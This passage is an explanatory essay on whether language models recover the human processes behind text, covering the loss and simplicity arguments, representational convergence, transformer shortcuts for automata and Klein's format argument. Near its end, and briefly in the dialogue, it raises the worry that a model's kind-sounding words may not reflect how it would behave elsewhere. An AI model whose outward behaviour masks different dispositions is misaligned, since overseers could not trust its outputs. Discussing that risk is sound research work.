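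DeLong (2026), in *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*, describes asking for the line-up at Ashford Meadow, the scene of a trial by combat in George R. R. Martin's story *The Hedge Knight*. The question has one definite answer, and he counted nine wrong answers in a row. Blending would explain this, since many lists of fictional knights look alike. But a poor memory in a system that reasons well about other things would also explain it, so the example is weaker evidence for blending than it looks.

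By the summer, DeLong's own experience was making him doubt his earlier view. After he worked through a difficult sentence of Cicero's with a language model, a reader remarked that a parrot that teaches you Latin does something the metaphor was meant to rule out. In *Stochastic Parrots & Subturing Minds*, DeLong (2026) agrees that the model, in use, does not act like a stochastic parrot, but adds that a printed commentary can also teach Latin without having a mind. In July he went further and questioned his standard explanation, that these models appear to think because more of human language is formulaic than we like to admit. Gemma 4, running on the computer under his dining-room table, was becoming a useful research assistant, and he wrote that he needed an explanation of why the models work so well.

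## The view that predicting outputs recovers the process behind them

One explanation for why language models work so well is that predicting text very well requires recovering the process that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, defended this view in March 2023 in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Miessler, in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, quotes him as calling text "a projection of the world". Sutskever said that a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress the statistics of text well. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he included in this process the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to act as they do, and he thought a network could deduce all of these by learning to predict the next token.

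*quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a person's text as the shadow of their thoughts and argues that a perfectly accurate model of the text would have to model the thoughts. The post adds that this describes the limit of performance, and that current methods may not come close to it.

Behind these remarks is an argument with five premises:

1. Some process produces the data.
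2. A model's loss, meaning its average penalty, is lowest only when its probabilities match those of the process.
3. Many functions fit the training examples equally well, and most of them fail on new ones.
4. Training favours the simple functions among them.
5. The simplest function that fits is the process itself, or something with the same structure.

If these premises are all true, training should tend to find the process. Few people dispute the first premise, and the next two are mathematical facts, so the disagreement is about simplicity.

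### What the lowest loss requires

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty comes in bits, and a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. Suppose the process produces each continuation x with probability p(x) and the model assigns it q(x). The average cost, called the cross-entropy, is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the unpredictability that remains for someone who knows the probabilities exactly. The divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), is the extra loss from using the wrong ones. It can't be negative, because the natural logarithm of a number t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over p gives −D ln 2 ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x), which is at most 0. So the loss reaches its minimum exactly when q equals p.

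Suppose that three in four writers continue "It was raining, so he took his" with "umbrella" and the rest with "hat". The entropy of the next word is 0.81 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit, and one that gives "umbrella" 0.9 has an average loss of 0.94 bits. Only a model that gives "umbrella" exactly 0.75 has an average loss of 0.81 bits.

This result concerns the probabilities of outcomes given the text. If a novelist rolls a die to decide what happens next, the best possible prediction gives each outcome a probability of one sixth. The die's tumbling is part of the process, but simulating it wouldn't improve a model's predictions, because the text doesn't record how the novelist threw the die. The result also covers only the contexts that the process produces, so a model can have the lowest possible loss and still give absurd answers to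 prompts that never occur.

The 2022 essay *Simulators* starts from matching the probabilities and compares a language model to the laws of physics. The laws determine how any situation develops, but they are distinct from the people and objects they govern. *Simulators* likewise distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the characters in the text it writes, which it calls simulacra. On this version of the view, training recovers a general rule for how text continues rather than any one writer's thinking, and the rule can be applied to people and situations that nobody has written about. The essay concedes that a text usually leaves out much of what determined the next word, and that several different "laws" might fit the training text but disagree elsewhere. It also points out that with unlimited data a huge table of frequencies would predict just as well, and that the laws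 are only a more compact way of storing the same information.

### Learning to multiply from 1% of the examples

Suppose the training data consists of products of two three-digit numbers, such as 347 × 268 = 92,996. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 such problems, and the corpus contains a random 1% of them, or 8,100. The answers lie between 10,000 and 998,001. A table that stores the corpus has a loss of 0 bits on the problems it contains. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 988,002 whole numbers in the range for any other problem, its loss on that problem is log₂ 988,002 ≈ 19.9 bits. A procedure that multiplies gives the right answer a probability of 1, so its loss is 0 bits on every problem. Since each problem has only one right answer, the entropy is zero, and the table's 19.9 bits are all divergence.

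Someone who interpolates can do much better than guess. Nearby stored problems show roughly how large the answer is, and the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Suppose interpolation narrows the answer to 201 consecutive numbers.

| Method | Bits per unseen product |
|---|---|
| Guess evenly over the whole range | 19.9 |
| Narrow the answer to 201 numbers by blending | 7.7 |
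| Do the same, and also work out the last digit | 4.3 |
| Multiply | 0 |

A network can achieve most of the reduction in loss by learning a couple of partial rules, so a falling loss doesn't show that it has learned the whole procedure.

With a better choice of examples, the error from interpolation falls to 0. In exactly 8,100 problems, both numbers are multiples of ten. Someone who stores the answers to these can find 347 × 268 by taking a weighted average of the answers to 340 × 260, 350 × 260, 340 × 270 and 350 × 270. Since 347 is seven tenths of the way from 340 to 350, and 268 is eight tenths of the way from 260 to 270, the weights are 0.06, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.56, and the average is exactly 92,996. But calculating the weights requires multiplying smaller numbers, such as 0.7 × 0.8 to get 0.56, so this person still has to know how to multiply.

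On the 8,100 problems in the corpus, the table and the multiplying procedure both have zero loss. So does every other function that gets those problems right, whatever answers it gives to the other 801,900. The number of such functions has about 4.8 million digits. In practice, language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a pure table would have a loss of 19.9 bits on each problem the first time it appeared. This favours procedures, but it doesn't explain why a network should be right about problems that never come up in training.

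### Simplicity as length

The usual answer is that the multiplying procedure is much simpler, with simplicity usually measured by length. Storing 8,100 answers at 19.9 bits each takes about 161,000 bits, while the instructions for long multiplication might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. The table is shorter only if the corpus has 120 products or fewer.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, one of the fullest statements of the recovery view, connects this with an idea that Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. A Solomonoff learner considers every possible program, drops those that contradict the data, and gives each of the others a weight of

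2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, so in the multiplication example the procedure has about 2 to the power 159,000 times the weight of the table. No computer can run this learner, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to find out what each one will do. The post hypothesizes that training a neural network finds the same kind of program in a completely different way.

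A procedure's length depends on the language it is written in. In a programming language with multiplication built in, the procedure is "a*b", which takes 24 bits. In a language that can only add 1, it takes many more. The shortest lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters when comparing a procedure with a table of 161,000 bits, but it can change which of two procedures is shorter when they differ by only 50 bits, as two ways of multiplying easily might.

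This is a problem for the last premise. A program that multiplies 347 by 268 by starting at zero and adding 347 268 times is shorter than one for long multiplication, which has to keep track of digits, columns and carries. If schoolchildren wrote the corpus, the shortest program that fits it computes the right function by a process that no schoolchild used. A transformer couldn't use that process either, at least not before writing its first token, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't carry out hundreds of additions in sequence. So being simple for a network is different from being a short program, and the process people use need not be either.

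The premise is more plausible if the data contains mistakes. Suppose the children get 5% of the products wrong, always by forgetting one of four carries, each equally often. A model that gives the correct product 95% probability and spreads the other 5% over all the numbers in the range has an average loss of about 1.28 bits per product. A model that divides the 5% equally among the four wrong answers a forgotten carry would produce has a loss of 0.39 bits, which is the entropy of the answers and the lowest loss possible. Training on these errors therefore rewards representing the carries, which training on correct answers alone does not. Human text is full of similar slips, hesitations and habits, and they are probably the best reason to expect a text predictor to learn something of how people think. But working out what a forgotten carry does to an answer is not the same as carrying, and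 critics reply that a predictor need not resemble what it predicts.

### Whether training prefers simple functions

In Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue about the dangers of AI, the character Simplicia argues that neural networks generalise because the map from weights to functions favours simple functions. As a first approximation, she treats training as a Bayesian update on the observation that a network with random weights fits the data.

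To see what this means, imagine setting all of a network's weights at random, over and over, and throwing away every network that gets a training example wrong. Let P(f) be the share of random settings that compute the function f. Among the networks that survive, the share that compute f is

P(f) / Σ P(g)

where the sum runs over all the functions g that fit the data. Simplicia's claim is that ordinary training produces roughly what picking a survivor would. If random weights mostly compute simple functions, most of the survivors will be simple too.

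We can calculate exactly how often a single unit with random parameters computes each rule. The unit takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and "no" otherwise. There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, 55% of draws give a unit that ignores its inputs, although "always yes" and "always no" are only two of the 16 rules. The unit computes "or" (at least one input is 1) in 4.2% of draws and "and" (both inputs are 1) in only 1.5%. It never computes "exactly one input is 1", because no single unit of this kind can.

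So random weights do produce some rules much more often than others, and the most common rules here are very simple. But "and" and "or" are equally simple by any ordinary standard, and this unit computes "or" almost three times as often. Writing the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 removes the difference. How often a rule appears therefore depends partly on its simplicity and partly on how well it suits the network's design and the way the inputs are written.

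The physicist Ard Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, applies the same idea to large networks through a well-known puzzle. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained a standard network to sort photographs into categories, and it did well on new photographs. They then gave the training photographs random labels and trained it again. The network learned the random labels almost perfectly but was useless on new photographs. It had learned the random labels by memorising them, so it had enough capacity to memorise the true labels too. The puzzle is why it learned something more general when the labels were true.

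*Deep learning as program synthesis* answers that the true labels, unlike the random ones, have a short explanation. A learner that prefers short programs will find a rule if one exists and otherwise use a lookup table. This is also consistent with the table of athletes' sports that the Google DeepMind team found.

Nobody has a measure of simplicity that predicts what training will find. Networks fail at the noisy odd-or-even problem, which a very short program solves, but succeed at predicting the shapes of proteins, for which nobody had found a short rule. Defenders can reply that a short program may be very hard to find among all the others that fit noisy data about as well, and that proteins must be more regular than they look. Both replies are reasonable, but they change the premise from training finding the simplest function to training finding functions that are easy for it to reach.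 If the only way to know which functions are easy to reach is to train a network, the premise can no longer be used to predict anything.

*Deep learning as program synthesis* acknowledges that much is missing from its account. A program is made of separate steps, but a network's weights vary continuously. If we gradually change the weights of a network that runs one program until it runs another, its behaviour also changes gradually, and there is no obvious point at which it stops running the first. The post has no settled definition of a program that would apply here. It also can't yet explain how training, which only takes small steps that lower the loss, finds good programs when searching for them directly takes far too long.

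Doomimir, Simplicia's opponent in the dialogue, makes a related objection. He agrees that the shortest program for clock arithmetic, where totals wrap round at a fixed number, would very likely keep working on inputs larger than any it had been tested on. But he argues that this result, for one task and a search that tries every program in order of length, doesn't show that gradient descent on web text generalises in the same way.

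### How much of the process a model might recover

Simplicia draws two conclusions, the second much stronger than the first. She first guesses that the simplest function that predicts web text is just a predictor of web text, with no hidden goals. Later she says that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, solves problems by "copying the cognitive steps that humans would use". That would be a fully homologous mechanism, but simplicity alone doesn't establish it, as the program that multiplies by repeated addition shows. Doomimir also objects that companies train their models further by reinforcement learning. Simplicia replies that a little reinforcement learning is harmless steering if most of the ability comes from pretraining. Companies have relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily since 2024, so her reply applies to less of what current models can do.

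Scott Alexander defends a more modest version in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He thinks people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the pressure that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about either. He makes the same point about learning within a lifetime. On a leading theory in neuroscience, brains learn by predicting their next sensory input, so a child learns to add partly because adding correctly is the only way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But someone who knows how to add can do it without trying to predict anything.

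Alexander's main example is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. This calculation is evidence against the idea that the model has only learned which tokens tend to follow which. It is much less clear that the model has recovered the process that produced the line breaks. As far as anyone knows, a typist who starts a new line near the margin doesn't rotate anything in six dimensions. Alexander replies that brains are just as strange at this level, and cites evidence that the cells that help people track their location use a doughnut-shaped code. He expects people and models to be alike at a higher level, where both have a model of the world, but allows that their algorithms will differ in some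 ways.

### Whether different models end up alike

If training brings networks closer to the process behind the data, networks that start from different places should end up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. Their hypothesis is that networks trained on photographs or on captions are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects, which correspond here to the photographs and captions.

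Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether the same items are close together in each. A network turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers, so for any image one can find the ten others with the closest lists. If three of those ten are also among the ten closest in a second network, the overlap for that image is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap across all the images. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned images from Wikipedia and checked whether an image's neighbours in the vision model corresponded to its caption's neighbours in the language model.

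Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that representations were more alike among models that did well on a wide range of tasks than among weaker ones. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations closer to those of the vision models. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ.

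Later work has narrowed the hypothesis without refuting it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can appear similar by chance. On many measures, two unrelated sets of representations score above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If each model has 30 layers, that match is the highest of 900 scores and may be high by chance.

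The remedy was to shuffle the data so that each image went with the wrong caption, then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. If s is the real score and τ is a level that the shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a popular measure that compares all the similarities in a collection at once, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between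 them is not easy to interpret.

Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the trend did not extend to newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models in November and found that whether it does depends on the captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and its match with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions that people had written to describe the images, it was 0.66. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Ability at school mathematics was not significantly related to the match, although Huh and colleagues had found a relation among older models.

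Herbst and colleagues also measured the size of the agreement, which was many times what chance would give but still partial. On the Wikipedia data, the best match between a leading vision model and a leading language model was 0.143, meaning they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Two language models, or two vision models, shared about five neighbours out of ten. With better captions, the match between vision and language rose above 0.3, higher than for some models trained specifically to connect images with text.

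### Why agreement between models is not enough

Photographs and captions have no symbols in common, so if a vision model's groupings of photographs resemble a language model's groupings of their captions, both probably reflect the world. But word statistics also reflect the world. Captions mention sand and waves together because the two occur together, so a language model could match a vision model to some extent by learning only which words appear together. The score doesn't show whether the language model has learned anything deeper about beaches.

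Two models can also agree because they share something other than the truth. For example, two people who extended a table of sines from the pattern in its printed numbers would agree on every intermediate result, though neither had measured a triangle. Models may have similar designs, similar training methods and largely the same internet data. The inputs used to test them also affect how much they agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the alignment. The paper adds that there is no consensus on what object the representations are converging to.

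Some philosophers object to inferring from agreement between models that the models are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but calls this inference unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence as a representation of the probabilities of events in the world. The 2026 paper replies that events and their probabilities are not themselves representations, so representations could not converge to them. It also argues that Huh and colleagues say too little about what knowledge of those probabilities would be.

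*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a network's internal activity is the same for every horse and for every cow seen at dusk. That activity might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow at dusk". A second network with the same pattern would match the first perfectly, but the match would not show which description is right. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation to carry out a task.

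*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity (2026)* formalizes the hypothesis by treating each kind of data, such as images or text, as the output of a separate generator applied to a shared hidden reality. Most methods for aligning representations assume that learning inverts these generators. Models will agree if learning does this, but their agreement doesn't prove that it does.

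Even a network that ran the generator backwards perfectly would recover only part of the process behind a text. It could infer the beach without recovering how the writer got from the beach to the sentence. Nearest neighbours show which items a network groups together, but two networks can form the same groups by different steps. A child who carries and a shopkeeper who rounds up and subtracts would both put 47 + 38 next to 46 + 39, because both sums are 85. To find out whether a network has recovered a process, researchers need to compare the network with that process. This is easiest when they already know the process, as with the rules of a board game or the law that governs an orbit.

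## The view that networks compute, but in their own way

A third view is that networks do work out their answers, but not by the procedure that produced the data. A shopkeeper who adds 38 to 47 by adding 40 and subtracting 2 is doing real arithmetic, but his method wouldn't show anyone how children add by carrying. Some people hold this view of language models because predicting a text is a different task from writing it. Others point to the design of transformers, which can't follow a long process step by step before producing a token.

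### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument from the task in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could never surpass the humans who wrote it. Like Sutskever, he held that predicting text means predicting the processes behind it, but he thought this made a model less likely to think like a person. One of his examples is a web page that prints hashes.

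A hash function turns any text into a short string that looks random. A common one, SHA-256, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to get from the hash back to the text. Suppose a page lists hashes, each followed by the sentence it came from. Whoever made the page started with the sentences and computed their hashes, but someone predicting the page from left to right sees each hash first and has to work out the sentence from it.

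Suppose the writer picks each sentence at random from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones. If the sentence comes before its hash, a predictor that can compute hashes loses 100 bits on the sentence and nothing on the hash. If the hash comes first, the same predictor loses 4 bits on each of the hash's 64 characters and then 100 on the sentence, or 356 bits in all. The lowest possible loss is still 100 bits, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could hash all 2¹⁰⁰ sentences in advance, and only one of them would fit after about 25 characters of the hash. At a trillion sentences a second, hashing them all would take about 40 billion years.

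The writer only had to run the function forwards, so the best possible predictor of the page would have to do something the writer couldn't. Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which records what happened in an experiment, and a news story, which may report something that no human could have foreseen. Tom Shlomi, a commenter, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If records of chess games named the winner first, a good enough predictor prompted with a winner could play better than the people in the records. Another commenter, titotal, replied that a chess engine would still play far better with the same amount of computing, because it is trained to win.

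In a comment below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader suggested that a real model asked to continue the page of hashes would print random characters, then a sentence unrelated to them. A network might do this even if it could run the hash function, because copying the writer would raise its loss. If it chose a sentence in advance and put nearly all its probability on that sentence's hash, it would get the first character right only one time in 16, and spreading the probability evenly would give a lower loss. So training would push the network away from the writer's procedure of choosing a sentence, hashing it and printing both. A second commenter objected that hashing likely sentences would help if the sentence were easy to guess. That is true, but the page would then be much easier to predict.

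### Whether a harder task leads to a different kind of thinking

Yudkowsky concluded more broadly that it would be surprising if these models thought as humans do, because predicting text is a different and harder task than being a human. He also pointed out that models learn to predict human mistakes, not to make them. A model predicting the answers of the child who forgets to carry has to work out the right answer as well as the wrong one.

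The AI researcher Jan Kulveit posted a reply the next day. He accepted that predicting text has no ceiling at the human level, but he rejected the conclusion drawn from this about how models think. He argued that human brains also make predictions, in their case of sensory input, and that without a limit on accuracy this is just as hard as predicting the internet. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, and whose brain therefore had to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, their difficulty can't explain why a model would think differently from a person.

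Kulveit thought the important differences between brains and networks were in their data, their design and the limits on their resources. Neither has the resources to predict everything, so each concentrates on the predictions that are most useful to it. When a person makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, imitating the process that causes it may be the most efficient way to predict it. Random mistakes are unpredictable, so devoting resources to them would do little to improve a network's predictions. On this account, limited resources could make a network's thinking more human in some places and less human in others.

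Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that models probably think in very unhuman ways. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task was much evidence of how they think. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has not learned to break the encryption, and we can learn nothing about how it chooses its moves from the difficulty of perfect play.

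Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant that being a human is not enough to solve the model's task. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this but thought it weaker than the post's original claim, and added that if the question is how models think, it should matter whether the task is different, not whether it is harder. The hash example depends mostly on a difference in order. The writer had the sentence first and the network doesn't, so the network can't use the writer's procedure. In much ordinary text the order is the same for both, so the argument gives less reason to expect different procedures there.

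*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a post from the following month, argues more cautiously that predicting a process well does not imply working in a similar way. For example, a programmer can predict what a short Python program will print by reading it line by line and keeping track of the variables. A computer arrives at the same output by translating the program into machine instructions and executing them. The post argues that similar mistakes are also weak evidence of working in a similar way, since there are many ways to get something wrong.

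A commenter disagreed about the mistakes. He thought the models of the time resembled a person making a snap judgement, because both were matching patterns. To test this, he suggested generating a partly predictable sequence, training people and a transformer on it, and seeing whether they made the same errors. The post's author found the idea interesting but said that no comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

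### Too few layers to follow every step

The argument from design begins with a limit on how many steps a transformer can run in sequence. Its layers run one after another, and each layer handles all the tokens at once. To produce one token, a 100-layer network can therefore run only about 100 stages of calculation in sequence, however long its input. But many processes take one step for every event, and a text may describe thousands of events.

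Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers cope with this. An automaton is a system with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the latest input and δ is the rule. A transformer could follow T inputs by using T layers, one for each input. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives exactly the same states but its number of layers grows more slowly than T. They leave out networks that store an answer for every possible sequence, since these would have to be enormous.

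Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut always exists, with a number of layers roughly proportional to the logarithm of T. A game with three cups and a coin under one of them illustrates how it works. Move A swaps the left and middle cups, and move B swaps the middle and right ones. A person could follow the coin one move at a time, or could work out what each pair of moves does to a coin in any position, without knowing where the coin is. The results for pairs can then be combined into results for fours, and those into results for eights. The table does this for the moves A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B.

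| Moves | A coin on the left goes to | A coin in the middle goes to | A coin on the right goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (A, B) | right | left | middle |
| 3–4 (A, A) | left | middle | right |
| 5–6 (B, A) | middle | right | left |
| 7–8 (A, B) | right | left | middle |
| 1–4 | right | left | middle |
| 5–8 | left | middle | right |
| 1–8 | right | left | middle |

A coin that starts on the left ends on the right, and following it move by move gives the same answer. The first four rows don't depend on one another, so a network can work them out at the same time. It can then do the same with the next two. Eight moves take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. A transformer can therefore find the coin despite the limit on its layers, but not by following each move in turn as a spectator does.

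Some automata need even fewer rounds. One example tracks a light that starts off and changes state each time someone presses its switch. In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, each 1 is a press and each 0 is no press. A person watching would see the light go on, off, on, off and on. A transformer can work out the final state in a single layer. Attention averages the eight inputs, which gives 0.625, and the feed-forward part converts this into a total of 5. Since 5 is odd, the light is on. The order of the inputs doesn't affect this calculation, which never uses the light's earlier states, such as its being off after the sixth input.

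Counters that go round a cycle work similarly. If today is Monday and the instructions are to move forward 3, 5, 6 and 2 days, the total is 16 days, or two weeks and two days, so the answer is Wednesday. *Partial Answer of How Transformers Learn Automata* (2025) describes a way to build such counters with a Fourier transform, which in effect turns each addition into a rotation. The construction uses the same number of layers however many instructions there are.

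A theorem from the 1960s, by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, explains why such short solutions are common. It shows how to break an automaton into a chain of simpler ones. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the simpler ones are just cyclic counters and memory cells that an input can reset. The length of the chain depends on the number of states, not the number of inputs, so a fixed number of layers is enough. The game with three cups belongs to this class, but the game with five cups doesn't if every rearrangement is allowed as a move. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can follow arbitrarily long games of this five-cup kind unless two classes of circuits that computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

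These results show what transformers can represent, but training might never find such solutions. When Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many different automata, however, the networks did learn shortcuts, which worked well on sequences like those in training and poorly on others, including longer ones. The light switch suggests one reason. If the training sequences never contain more than 20 presses, nothing in training determines what the feed-forward part does with a total of 35. A system that repeated the rule for a single press could handle 35 presses the same way it handled 20.

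*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) looked more closely at what language models learn when they train on shuffles of several objects. If a model followed the shuffles one at a time, only about six of the arrangements in a sequence of 100 should be readable from its internal activity after the sixth layer. If it combined them in pairs, then fours, then eights, about 64 should be readable. Across models of different sizes and designs, the researchers found the pattern expected from combining shuffles and no evidence of the pattern expected from following them one at a time.

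Some of the models also used a heuristic, a partial rule that narrows down the answer. Every arrangement requires either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a model can work out which as easily as it can track the light switch. For five objects, this rules out 60 of the 120 arrangements, and the model then used the hierarchical method to choose among the rest. Chance differences between training runs determined whether a model learned this mixture or the purely hierarchical method, and the mixture was sometimes much less reliable on long sequences. Models trained on the same data can therefore learn at least two different procedures, and neither is the one that generated the data.

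This is some of the best evidence for the third view, because the generating process is completely known and the models print the correct arrangement after every shuffle. But the hierarchical method doesn't work out the answer after the sixth shuffle from the answer after the fifth, as a spectator would, so losing the fifth answer wouldn't affect the sixth. The task is artificial, though, and following a story may involve much more than rearranging objects.

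### What changes when a model writes out its steps

The limit on layers applies to one pass through the network, but a model makes a new pass for every token it writes. If it writes down where the coin is after each move, the next pass only has to read the last position and apply one more move, so the chain of steps can be as long as the text. Liu and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for the unreliability of shortcuts. They trained transformers with a built-in bias toward recent tokens to write out the intermediate states, and the networks readily learned the step-by-step solution.

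Yudkowsky complained that GPT-4 must predict, in perhaps 200 steps, words that a person may have spent hours choosing. That limit still applies to each token, but current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The argument from depth then applies only to the computation of each token. The written steps may match human ones while the network produces each of them by a shortcut, as a child doing addition on paper might carry correctly but know 7 plus 8 by heart.

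Christiano suggested a way to find out how much a model gains from copying human reasoning steps. Someone could ask it to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately ask it to predict what a person would write when reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gave better forecasts, part of the model's ability would come from copying steps that work for both people and the model. He thought each method was better in some respects, because a model has much unspoken knowledge that people lack. He also expected the advantage of copying to disappear in models far more capable than people. The test has become harder to interpret since 2023, because companies now reward models for reasoning that reaches the right answer, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way.

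### Klein's argument that the format is wrong

The philosopher Colin Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues that language models are models of the corpus, the body of text they trained on, and not of the human abilities that produced it. His argument is about format, which is how a system structures its information, not what the information is about. He distinguishes three kinds of format. A sublinear format, such as a set, has no order. A linear format, such as a list, has one order, from first to last. A supralinear format, such as a tree or a graph, has more structure, because its parts can be connected in several ways.

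He argues that a transformer does not process language as people do, because people need supralinear formats to handle language and a transformer's format is at most linear. He bases the claim about people on findings from cognitive science, starting with Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1950s.

Klein bases the second premise, the unusual one, on two mathematical properties. The basic operations of a transformer ignore order. Without position markers, a network with access to all the words would treat "cats eat fish and" and "fish eat cats and" alike. Transformers handle order only because designers add information about position to each token at the start. Klein therefore compares the basic format to a bag of Scrabble tiles.

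Most language models also have a mask, which prevents each token from drawing on later ones. This gives them the other property, which Klein calls substring invariance. A model processes "When lions eat humans" the same way on its own as at the start of a longer sentence. The mask puts the tokens in an order, so the format is at least linear. But Klein thinks the mask also rules out any richer format. In "To fish, you need a rod", the word "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. A reader can tell which only from the later words, and a model with a mask can't go back and change what it computed at "fish".

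Klein admits that this argument is not conclusive. The model could leave "fish" unchanged and store the corrected structure of the whole sentence at a later token. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, since every position would have to be able to hold structures of any complexity. However, the hierarchical method that Li and colleagues found does something rather similar, because the last position ends up with the combined effect of everything before it. Storing a sentence is harder, since five objects have only 120 arrangements and sentences have no such limit. But most real sentences are short, and people also lose track when clauses nest too deeply.

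Klein allows that one can build a richer format out of a simpler one, as programmers build graphs out of lists, and he thinks brains probably build maps out of simpler operations in neurons. If brains may do this, we can't rule out that a transformer does too just by looking at its basic operations. Klein points out that in the early OpenAI model he examined, the original position information is hard to find after the first layer. But he measured this by comparing the model's activity with the original position signals, and a network could keep the information in another form.

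The first premise is safer, but Klein notes that someone could reverse his argument and say that if transformers can do so much with so little structure, perhaps people can too. He rejects this because the evidence from cognitive science is extensive and because brains have to save energy, which structured formats help them do.

Drawing on Liu and colleagues, Klein suggests that a language model uses shortcuts to compute the states of some automaton that could have produced the corpus. For texts of limited length such an automaton always exists, since an enormous lookup table would qualify, and Klein thinks the success of transformers may show that a much smaller one is enough. He says it need not resemble the automaton behind human language. But it could, and he doesn't say which automaton a given model has learned. This part of the paper therefore describes how the third view could be true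 more than it provides evidence for it.

Klein doesn't mean to belittle language models. He compares them and people to butterflies, hummingbirds and honey possums, which all evolved long tongues because they feed on nectar. In his view, the corpus explains the abilities of language models as the flowers explain the tongues, because existing text contains so many patterns for producing more text. In biological terms, the likeness between people and models would be analogy rather than homology. In a note from August 2025, Klein says he stands by the general argument but is not entirely happy with the draft, and he invites comments, particularly on substring invariance.

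### The actress who plays a drunk

The third view has a worrying consequence for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. If a model produces the words of a kind person by a different procedure than a kind person would use, those words may be poor evidence of what the model would do in other circumstances.

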